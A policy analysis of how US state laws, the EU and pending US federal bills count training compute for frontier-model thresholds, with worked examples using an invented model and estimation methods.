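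The office is new. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The office opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

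California's legislature kept control of the definitions. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Amendments replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state's Office of Emergency Services can make regulations under SB 53, but only to recognise federal rules on incident reporting as an alternative to California's own.

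The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions, including "frontier model", and the legislature decides whether to act. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result, as well as comparable thresholds elsewhere and public comments.

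Although a narrow count is easier to game, these criteria favour it. Developers plan pre-training compute in advance but may extend reinforcement learning for as long as it keeps helping, and outsiders would struggle to check how much compute went into a private synthetic dataset.

On its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, and as of August 2026 the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

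Illinois's emergency management agency administers the state's act in consultation with the Attorney General. The act gives the agency no general power to make rules, so any such power would have to come from another statute. The guidance the agency must issue concerns federal laws that can substitute for the Illinois requirements, and its first report recommending changes is due in 2029. A different bill with the same title, the Illinois General Assembly's SB 3312 (2026), would have required the state's technology department to review the definitions, but the enacted law has no such provision.

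The New York and Illinois agencies can also interpret the count through individual cases. Both laws require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and after a hearing, either agency can fine a developer that fails to file. A developer could argue in its defense that its model is below 10^26 operations, and the agency would then have to decide what to count. Each agency decides what information the statement must contain, so it could ask for a compute total and an explanation of the method. The provisions on fines refer to a "large frontier model", a term that neither law defines.

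In California, only a court or new legislation could give an authoritative reading of the law. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. Employees can also sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. That protection covers only staff of frontier developers, so an employer could contest the compute count to argue that it isn't one. A California ruling would not bind judges in New York or Illinois, but the shared wording would make it persuasive there.

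None of the three states appears to have issued guidance on counting operations by early December 2026.

| Question | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does post-training count? | Yes: fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Yes, in the same words | Yes, in the same words |
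| Does generating synthetic data count? | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Does a teacher model's compute count in distillation? | Silent | Silent; the amendment removed a clause covering distilled models | Silent |
| Do discarded runs count? | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Which estimation methods may developers use? | Silent | Silent; the new office could make a rule | Silent |

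## What have US federal rules counted, and what do pending bills propose?

As of December 2026, the US government appears to enforce no federal rule that tells AI developers how to count training operations. The Treasury Department's outbound investment rule, in effect since January 2025, bars certain US investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems trained using more than 10^25 operations, and it sets lower thresholds for some other cases. But the rule binds investors rather than developers, and it doesn't list which training steps to count.

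Other federal action in 2026 has mostly been voluntary or aimed at particular companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic the same month, requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Because this requirement names the models, it doesn't depend on how many operations were used to train them.

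The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, doesn't appear to address compute measurement. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could apply only to models above a compute threshold, but the reported terms don't include one.

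### Three earlier federal rules

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. It didn't define "trained", and its threshold didn't mention fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or synthetic data. The figure was meant to be temporary. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to replace it with more detailed technical conditions and keep them up to date, and those conditions could have included a counting rule.

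The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that peak would take just under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the order's reporting duties permanent. Developers would have had to notify the department before "conducting any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". The proposal defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but didn't address the compute used to generate data.

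The proposed rule also applied the threshold to a training run, whereas the order had applied it to a model. Suppose a developer pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later used 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations is above the order's threshold. Under the proposal, the developer could have argued that it had conducted two separate runs, each too small to report. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

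The export framework Commerce issued that month came closest to a real counting rule. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The count included pre-training and later training such as fine-tuning, but not the "collection and curation" of training data.

That wording settled whether post-training counted, but it was less clear about synthetic data. A developer could have treated text written by another model as part of data collection and excluded the compute used to generate it, though the department could have replied that generating text is different from collecting it. Nobody had to resolve the point, because in May 2025 the department told its officers not to enforce the framework, shortly before most of its requirements were due to apply.

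### What the 2026 proposals cover

The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that high compute thresholds are common in US bills. But only two of this year's main federal proposals have a published compute definition, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote both.

| Proposal | Covered models | Operations to count | Agency role in the count | Status, early December 2026 |
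|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | More than 10^26 operations | Original training run and later modifications of the same model | None in the definition | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | More than 10^26 operations | Original training run and later modifications of a preceding model | Commerce can raise the threshold and must define "substantial modification" | Introduced; referred to two House committees |
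| Senate draft (September) | Models with the most advanced capabilities | No published rule | No published rule | Under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Definition not reported | Not reported | Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Not introduced; under revision |
| SAFE AI Act (November) | Frontier models, with no figure in the announcement | None announced | None announced | Outline only |

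Roll Call reports that Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on 4 June to gather comments. The part on frontier models then became a separate bill, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* describes as developed within the draft's wider framework.

### Small changes to the state wording

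Both texts adapt the wording of the California, New York and Illinois laws, which include in the total the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other modifications. Like the state laws, the proposed federal definitions don't mention synthetic data, distillation, merged models or discarded runs, and they give no formula or margin of error.

The versions of the sentence differ in how they treat later training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) counts modifications that the developer of a model applies "to such model". The state laws instead refer to changes that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model".

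Suppose a developer trains version 1 with 7 × 10^25 operations and turns it into version 2 with another 4 × 10^25. Under the state wording, version 1 is the preceding model, so the total for version 2 is 1.1 × 10^26. Under the June draft, the total is the same if the two versions are the same model. If version 2 is a new model, the developer could argue that only the 4 × 10^25 operations belong to it, and that neither version reaches the threshold. A developer could then try to avoid the law by renaming its updates, which the EU's lifecycle rule prevents.

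The FRONTIER Act closes this gap. In the bill text on Trahan's website, the total includes any "substantial modification the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so operations add up from one version to the next. In California's law, the words "the person has used, or intends to use" make it doubtful whether the law covers a firm that continues training someone else's model. The bill omits these words, so it is somewhat more likely than California's law to cover such a firm, as is Illinois's law.

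But the FRONTIER Act creates a new problem by using "substantial modification" both for the compute count and for new transparency reports, with a definition that suits only the reports. California uses "material" for the count and "substantially modified" for the reports. The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, such as releasing the model's weights, adding a feature or letting users fine-tune the model in a new way.

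Those examples have little to do with training compute, since releasing weights takes no training. The definition also covers only changes to a frontier model, but the sentence on counting compute has to apply to models that are still below 10^26 operations.

A developer could try to exploit this. Suppose it trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 2 × 10^25 for continued pre-training, in which the model goes on learning from large amounts of general text. The developer could argue that the total is still 9 × 10^25, because the added work is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning, and can't be a "substantial modification" when the model wasn't yet a frontier model. A court would probably reject this argument, because the basic definition covers the operations with which a model "was trained", and continued pre-training is training. Still, Congress could remove the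 doubt by using a different term in the counting sentence.

The phrase "other substantial modification", like "other material modifications" in California's law, also leaves open whether minor fine-tuning counts. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) suggests that only substantial fine-tuning does, because it describes the total as the original training run plus "any subsequent substantial modification" and doesn't mention fine-tuning separately. A summary from one sponsor's office is weak evidence of what a law means, but a developer just below the threshold would cite it.

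### Who could write a federal counting rule

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require the office to write several regulations. The three due within 180 days of enactment do not address how to count compute. They would cover minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of independent verification organizations (outside bodies that assess developers), and the criteria for deciding which modifications are substantial.

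The criteria for modifications could affect the count indirectly, because the counting sentence uses the same term. For example, if the Under Secretary decided that small routine updates aren't substantial, developers could leave them out of the total. But the office would have to work within a definition about deployment, so it couldn't easily turn the criteria into a list of countable operations.

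The Under Secretary could also set the format of the reports and other submissions the bill requires. The office might use this power to ask large developers, which would have to register with it, for their compute totals and how they calculated them. The answers would provide useful data on counting practices but wouldn't establish which practice is correct.

Commerce could publish its own interpretation of the definition without a specific instruction from Congress. But since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A court could treat Commerce's guidance as informed opinion and still reach a different total.

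The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. The office must review the threshold at least every two years and consider whether an increase is warranted, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Any increase takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

This one-way power fits the bill's reasoning about cheaper computing better than its reasoning about better algorithms. Cheaper computing brings more developers above a fixed threshold, including some whose models may be well behind the frontier, and raising the threshold would exempt them. Better algorithms also let a developer reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could fall below 10^26. Covering it would require lowering the threshold, which only Congress could do.

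Raising the threshold is also a crude substitute for a counting rule. If the office concluded that developers were counting too much compute, it could raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26, but this would exempt every model between the old and new thresholds, regardless of how its developer had counted.

The June draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, a basis in statute. Its duties would include developing methods for testing AI systems and working with foreign counterparts on compatible standards. Those duties could plausibly include studying how to measure compute, but the draft's definition of a frontier model doesn't refer to the Center or to any standard it might produce.

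The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a federal testing programme. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of covered systems, which might in principle include a counting method or drop compute altogether. But Biometric Update reports that approval would take a joint resolution of Congress, which requires votes in both chambers. Even a technical correction could therefore take as long as an ordinary amendment.

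### Company size as an additional test

Both of Obernolte and Trahan's texts combine compute with company size, and no published federal text replaces compute with size. Under the June draft, a company is a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A company with large investments and no sales would not qualify, however much compute it used. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this revenue test among the draft's differences from the state laws.

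The FRONTIER Act drops the revenue test for its lowest tier, so a developer that crosses 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents even if it has no revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the change and interprets these duties as starting on the day training crosses the threshold. If that is right, a developer needs to keep a running total of its compute and know before training starts whether to include the compute it has already used for synthetic data.

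Heavier duties depend on money as well as compute:

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Gross revenue | AI-related development spending |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The figures for both upper tiers cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. At the prices Clark used, and with his allowance for bugs and failed runs, training a model just above the threshold would cost roughly $104 million, about a tenth of the spending that would put a developer in the large tier. For a developer that size, the compute count alone determines whether the bill applies. It also determines whether the Secretary of Commerce could use the bill's emergency power to suspend the model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

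The bill is much more precise about counting dollars than about counting operations. It lists the activities whose costs go into the spending total, including training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. These costs count regardless of how a company treats them in its accounts or tax returns, and the total is calculated as of the first day of each month. The definition of a frontier model has no comparable instructions for counting compute, although every developer has to pass that compute test before the spending tiers matter.

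### Proposals that may not use compute

The Senate draft may avoid the counting problem because its scope would depend on which models are the "most advanced" in what they can do. According to Reuters, the US companies with such models include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the Reuters report, which covers talks on the bill between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some unsafe models.

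A test that measured capability directly would not need a compute total. But the senators had not published the bill's text when Stan wrote in September, and "most advanced" may be only an aide's description of its aim. The final text could identify those models by counting operations, much as the state laws do.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, is harder to classify. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) writes that the bill's thresholds mirror California's AI laws, but this refers to the harm that would justify blocking a model: more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. This comparison doesn't establish that the draft adopts California's compute threshold or counting rule.

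The draft would leave the executive branch little room to fill gaps. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. If the draft does rely on compute, an unclear definition could be hard to fix for the same reason. Anthropic has promised to revise the wording on which state laws the bill would override, and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

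In the House, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers for frontier models, but gives no compute figure. Jacobs describes the plan as "built to adapt as the technology changes", which could mean giving an agency power over the definition of frontier models. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text.

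*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another plan from November, proposes that federal standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health bodies agree within six months on a scale of hazard levels for AI models, with required safeguards for each level. It bases the scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

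Under such a scheme, a developer's duties would depend on what its model could do, so two models with the same training compute could face different rules. The agencies would still need a way to choose which models to assess first. If they used training compute, they would have to decide what to count.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology the day it was introduced, and LegiScan showed no further action as of early September. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

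## How far apart can the totals for one model be?

Few developers publish how much compute each stage of training takes, so the clearest way to compare the laws is to apply them to an invented model. Training it would take close to 10^26 operations, where the counting rule can decide whether an American law applies.

### An invented model

The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula for pre-training compute counts only the 400 billion *active* parameters. The developer trains the model on 25 trillion tokens. A larger teacher model with 1 trillion active parameters generated 10 trillion of those tokens, which the developer keeps private.

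| Part of development (invented figures) | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 400 billion × 25 trillion × 6 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Private synthetic data | 1 trillion × 10 trillion × 2 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Post-training | Assumed | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Teacher's own training | 1 trillion × 25 trillion × 6 | 15.0 × 10^25 |
| Recomputation | 400 billion × 25 trillion × 2 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Discarded runs | Assumed | 3.0 × 10^25 |
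| Training the reward model | Assumed | 0.2 × 10^25 |

The post-training figure covers generating the model's attempts at each task, scoring them and updating the weights. The recomputation figure assumes the developer repeats the whole forward pass during pre-training to save memory.

| Counting rule | What it includes | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, one reading of Executive Order 14110 | Pre-training | 6.0 × 10^25 | No |
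| California, narrow reading | Pre-training and post-training | 8.5 × 10^25 | No |
| EU list | Pre-training, post-training and private synthetic data | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |

The model exceeds 10^26 only under the EU list. The EU total is 24% higher than the narrow Californian total and 75% higher than the total for pre-training alone.

California's law doesn't mention synthetic data, so the model's total under it could be either 8.5 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26, which are on opposite sides of the state's threshold. New York and Illinois use the same wording, so the total is uncertain there too, as it would be under the FRONTIER Act.

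The revoked executive order can also be read in more than one way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind AI models, reads the order as counting pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data, and uses the same method for its own estimates. This method gives 8.5 × 10^25 for this model, so anyone relying on such an estimate would put the total below 10^26, even if a Californian court would count the synthetic data.

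### The same gap at the EU's threshold

The choice of rule doesn't affect this developer's position in the EU, because pre-training compute alone is six times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but it does affect developers of models trained with about a tenth as much compute.

Suppose every figure except the token counts shrinks to a tenth, so that the model has 40 billion active parameters and its teacher has 100 billion. Pre-training then takes 6.0 × 10^24 operations, and adding post-training brings the total to 8.5 × 10^24. The EU total is 1.05 × 10^25. A developer that reused its narrow Californian count in Europe would wrongly conclude that the presumption of systemic risk didn't apply.

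The European and American thresholds are nominally a factor of ten apart, but because the counting rules differ, no single conversion factor works for every model. If a developer scaled up the original invented model until the narrow Californian count reached 10^26, the EU total would be about 1.24 × 10^26, or roughly 12 times the EU's threshold. If California counted only pre-training, the EU total would be 17.5 times the EU's threshold. For a model trained without private synthetic data, the EU list and the narrow Californian reading give the same total, so the distance is a factor of ten.

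### What could widen the gap

How much synthetic data adds depends on the size of the teacher and how much it writes. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, so:

synthetic data compute ÷ pre-training compute = 1/3 × (teacher's active parameters ÷ model's active parameters) × (tokens generated ÷ tokens used in pre-training)

For the invented model, this is 1/3 × 2.5 × 0.4, or one third. The share would be larger if the developer were more selective. To keep 10 trillion tokens while discarding three out of four samples, the developer would need the teacher to generate 40 trillion, which takes 8.0 × 10^25 operations. The EU total would rise to 1.65 × 10^26, while the narrow Californian total would stay at 8.5 × 10^25. Publishing the dataset would instead lower the EU total to the narrow Californian one.

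The state laws don't mention recomputation, but counting it could take the model over California's threshold even if synthetic data doesn't count. Adding recomputation to the narrow Californian count gives 1.05 × 10^26. This matches the EU total only because the invented figures for recomputation and synthetic data are equal.

Counting the teacher's own training would make the largest difference. If the developer had made the new model by pruning the teacher, the EU's rule on reused weights could bring the total to 2.55 × 10^26 operations.

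Counting everything in the first table gives 3.07 × 10^26, about five times the figure for pre-training alone. No current law clearly requires that count.

### When another firm builds on the model

Suppose the developer now publishes the invented model's weights, and an unrelated firm spends 3.0 × 10^25 operations on further reinforcement learning.

Under the European Commission's one-third rule, the second firm's limit is a third of the original model's cumulative total, which the second firm may not know.

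| What the second firm knows about the original | Figure it would use | One-third limit | Is 3.0 × 10^25 above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full EU total | 1.05 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and post-training compute | 8.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Model size and number of training tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Nothing it can base an estimate on | 10^25, the EU's fallback | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

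The same modification is therefore below the limit if the firm knows the full EU total, and above it otherwise. An outsider can usually estimate only pre-training compute, from the model's size and token count, which gives a stricter limit than the correct total would. If the firm exceeds its limit, the modified model automatically counts as a systemic-risk model, so nobody has to add the two firms' operations together.

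California's law adds the two firms' compute together, at least for the model. The modified model's total is 1.15 × 10^26 on the narrow reading and 1.35 × 10^26 if synthetic data counts, so it is a frontier model either way. But the second firm has used only 3.0 × 10^25 operations itself, so on the most natural reading of the law it has no duties. The first firm is a frontier developer only if its synthetic data counts, so on the narrow reading the modified model is a frontier model but has no frontier developer.

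Guides to the law tend to describe the model's total without addressing who performed the operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as covering "cumulative compute" from initial training and later modifications. JD Supra's *California SB 53* advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and estimate its cumulative compute. A firm that followed this advice would correctly estimate at least 1.15 × 10^26 operations for the modified model, but it still wouldn't know whether the law applied to the firm.

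The second firm's training would have just reached the fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. But that threshold applied only if the original model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, which depends on whether the compute used to generate its synthetic data counts.

### A real case: Cursor and Kimi

The EU's one-third limit is low compared with some recent modifications. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, released a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the link to Kimi K2.5 became known only after Moonshot's employees examined Composer 2.

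Moonshot's statement on the release credits Cursor with continued pre-training and "high-compute RL [reinforcement learning] training" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026). The Decoder reports the quarter as a share of pre-training, but Robinson's own words refer to compute for the whole model.

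Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, and Cursor has confirmed that it started from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to Cursor.

If these shares are right, Cursor used about three times as much compute for Composer 2 as training the original model took, and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5. When the Commission set the one-third limit in July 2025, it expected few modifications to reach it. Eight months later, Composer 2 appears to have used about nine times that limit.

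The absolute totals are less certain. Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads a chart from Cursor as showing that 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute went into Kimi K2, another 7.5% into the further training that produced K2.5, and the remaining 85% into Cursor's own training. This would put the total at about 4.0 × 10^25 operations, with 6.0 × 10^24 from Moonshot and 3.4 × 10^25 from Cursor.

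On those figures, the original model is below the EU's 10^25 threshold, but Cursor's own training exceeds it, so Cursor's model would be over the threshold whether or not Moonshot's operations counted. The model is below California's 10^26 threshold even with both companies' operations included. However, BestHub is a weak source, and a specialised coding model may not be general enough for the EU's rules on general-purpose models to apply.

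Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI and says it is using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, that would be roughly 4 × 10^26 operations, well above the American thresholds. Because the model is being trained from scratch, the total would not depend on whether another firm's earlier operations are counted.

### How realistic are the invented figures?

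The invented model is about the right size for testing a 10^26 threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that the company has clarified that this figure includes post-training, but doesn't mention synthetic data. If one of these models took 9 × 10^25 operations on Anthropic's count, and generating private training data for it took another 1.5 × 10^25, its total would exceed 10^26 on the EU's list.

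The invented model's proportions are harder to check. Pre-training is 57% of its EU total, but a 2025 analysis of problems with using compute in AI policy, by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, puts pre-training at 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. At those proportions, a model with 6.0 × 10^25 operations of pre-training would have had a total of at most 6.7 × 10^25, and the choice of counting rule would seldom have mattered.

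**Post-training.** The invented figure for post-training is 42% of pre-training compute, which is high for models released up to early 2025. Erben and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in 2024, took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of its pre-training compute. They put post-training at about 20% of total training compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Epoch AI gives a similar figure for a related model, R1-Zero, estimating that reinforcement learning took one-fifth as much compute as pre-training. It guesses that the additional training for OpenAI's o1 took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, its assumed base model.

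The invented figure may well be too low for a model from late 2026. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. That pace couldn't continue once reinforcement learning took up much of a developer's budget, but it could have closed the gap with pre-training within months. Cursor's 75% and 85% shares also suggest the figure is low, but they include continued pre-training, and later training naturally makes up a larger share when a company starts from another firm's model.

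If post-training took as much compute as pre-training, the invented model's total would be 1.2 × 10^26 on the narrow Californian reading and 1.4 × 10^26 on the EU list. The model would exceed 10^26 whether or not California counted synthetic data. A count limited to pre-training would still give 6.0 × 10^25, half the narrow Californian total.

**Synthetic data.** The invented figure for generating synthetic data is a third of pre-training compute, which is probably high for most models of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example. But developers now use models for more than writing text. Epoch AI says Kimi K2's developers had models generate practice environments for post-training, with tools, tasks and marking criteria. Developers also use models to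 grade, filter and rewrite existing data. It's often unclear whether this work counts as synthetic data generation.

In some kinds of training, generation takes nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so generation took more than 500 times as much compute as training. Language models don't normally search this heavily, but a developer that adopted a similar method would get very different totals depending on whether generation counted.

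**The teacher's own training.** Training the teacher in the example took 2.5 times as much compute as pre-training the new model. The ratio can be far higher when the new model is small. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities. It used about 3% of the teacher's training compute, a ratio of more than 30 to 1. If a developer uses one teacher for many students, adding the teacher's full training compute to each student's total would count the same operations repeatedly.

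**Recomputation.** The invented figure is the most compute that repeating the forward pass once can add to pre-training. Many training runs repeat only part of the pass, so the figure is too high for them.

**Discarded runs.** The invented figure is almost certainly too low if the term covers all the experiments behind a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the estimated cost of the final training of released models with their developers' total spending on research compute.

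| Company | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The total spending figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from their stock market listing documents. According to Epoch AI, the OpenAI estimate relies on media reports. Denain and Wu estimated final training costs from assumed chip prices and utilisation. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models and falls to about 12% without their final training costs, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%.

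At the three companies, other research cost 3.4 to 9.4 times as much as final training. Applying those multiples directly to the example's 8.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and post-training would give 2.9 × 10^26 to 8.0 × 10^26 operations for other research, at least nine times the figure for discarded runs.

That range is too high for one model's discarded runs because the spending includes synthetic data, basic research and work for other models. Denain and Wu also warn that a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle between runs and during debugging. The invented figure is more plausible if it covers only failed attempts at this model.

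**Training the reward model.** Little evidence has been published on how much compute this takes. Epoch AI describes reward models as a substantial use of compute but gives no figure. Erben and colleagues calculated that Tülu 3 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 5 × 10^20 operations in a later stage of training, when developers adjust the model using pairs of better and worse answers. That is about one eighty-thousandth of the model's pre-training compute, compared with one thirtieth for the reward model in the example. The comparison is loose because this method doesn't require training a separate reward model. Developers that train large models to check mathematical proofs or code could use far more compute.

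Newer disclosures don't fill these gaps. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how it allocates compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of research compute in one week of July, and research driven by AI took about 12%. Those categories describe the purpose of the work, so a regulator couldn't use them to work out how much compute went into pre-training, reinforcement learning or synthetic data.

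### Which choices move the total most?

The table ranks each choice by how much it would change the invented model's EU total of 1.05 × 10^26.

| Choice | Change to the EU total | Likely size in practice | Treatment under current laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the teacher's own training | +143% | Much larger for small models with large teachers | EU excludes it for distillation; states don't mention it |
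| Add discarded runs | +29% | Much larger if all experiments count | EU excludes experiments that only teach people lessons; states don't mention them |
| Leave out post-training | −24% | Probably larger for recent models | EU and states include it |
| Leave out private synthetic data | −19% | Smaller for many models, but larger with heavy filtering | EU includes it; states don't mention it |
| Add recomputation | +19% | Often smaller | EU excludes it; states don't mention it |
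| Add the reward model's training | +2% | Uncertain | EU excludes it; states don't mention it |

With more realistic proportions, discarded runs could have the largest effect on the total, and leaving out post-training could cut it by more than half. But neither is likely to cause much legal disagreement between the EU and US states. Both count post-training, and a state court would have to read "the original training run" very broadly to include every experiment.

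The compute used to generate private synthetic data is the most important difference in practice, because the EU clearly counts it and the states might not. Recomputation could matter nearly as much for a developer close to 10^26 operations, but the state laws probably exclude it because it doesn't change the finished model.

The choices that add the most operations don't necessarily add the most capability. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1 in its high-effort setting, which had additional reasoning training and more time to think before answering. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On hard mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI argues that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the results. For the invented model, reasoning training equal to 10% of pre-training compute would add 6.0 × 10^24 operations.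 This could improve the model substantially, but its total would stay on the same side of 10^26 under all three counting rules.

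## How much does the method of estimation change the total?

Two developers who agree on which steps to count can still report different numbers for the same model. The invented model's pre-training took 6.0 × 10^25 operations. Here that figure stays fixed and only the method of estimating it changes.

Suppose the developer used Nvidia H100 chips and a 16-bit number format. The European Commission puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second in one of its worked examples. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes about 42 million chip-hours, or 44 days on 40,000 chips.

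### Mistakes with hardware records

Multiplying chips, time, peak speed and utilisation gives the right total only if all four inputs are right and fit together.

| What the estimator does | Estimate | Compared with the true total |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right inputs | 6.0 × 10^25 | Same |
| Leaves out utilisation | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 times |
| Applies 40% to the chip's 8-bit peak speed | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 times |
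| Uses a utilisation figure that includes recomputation | 8.0 × 10^25 | 1.33 times |
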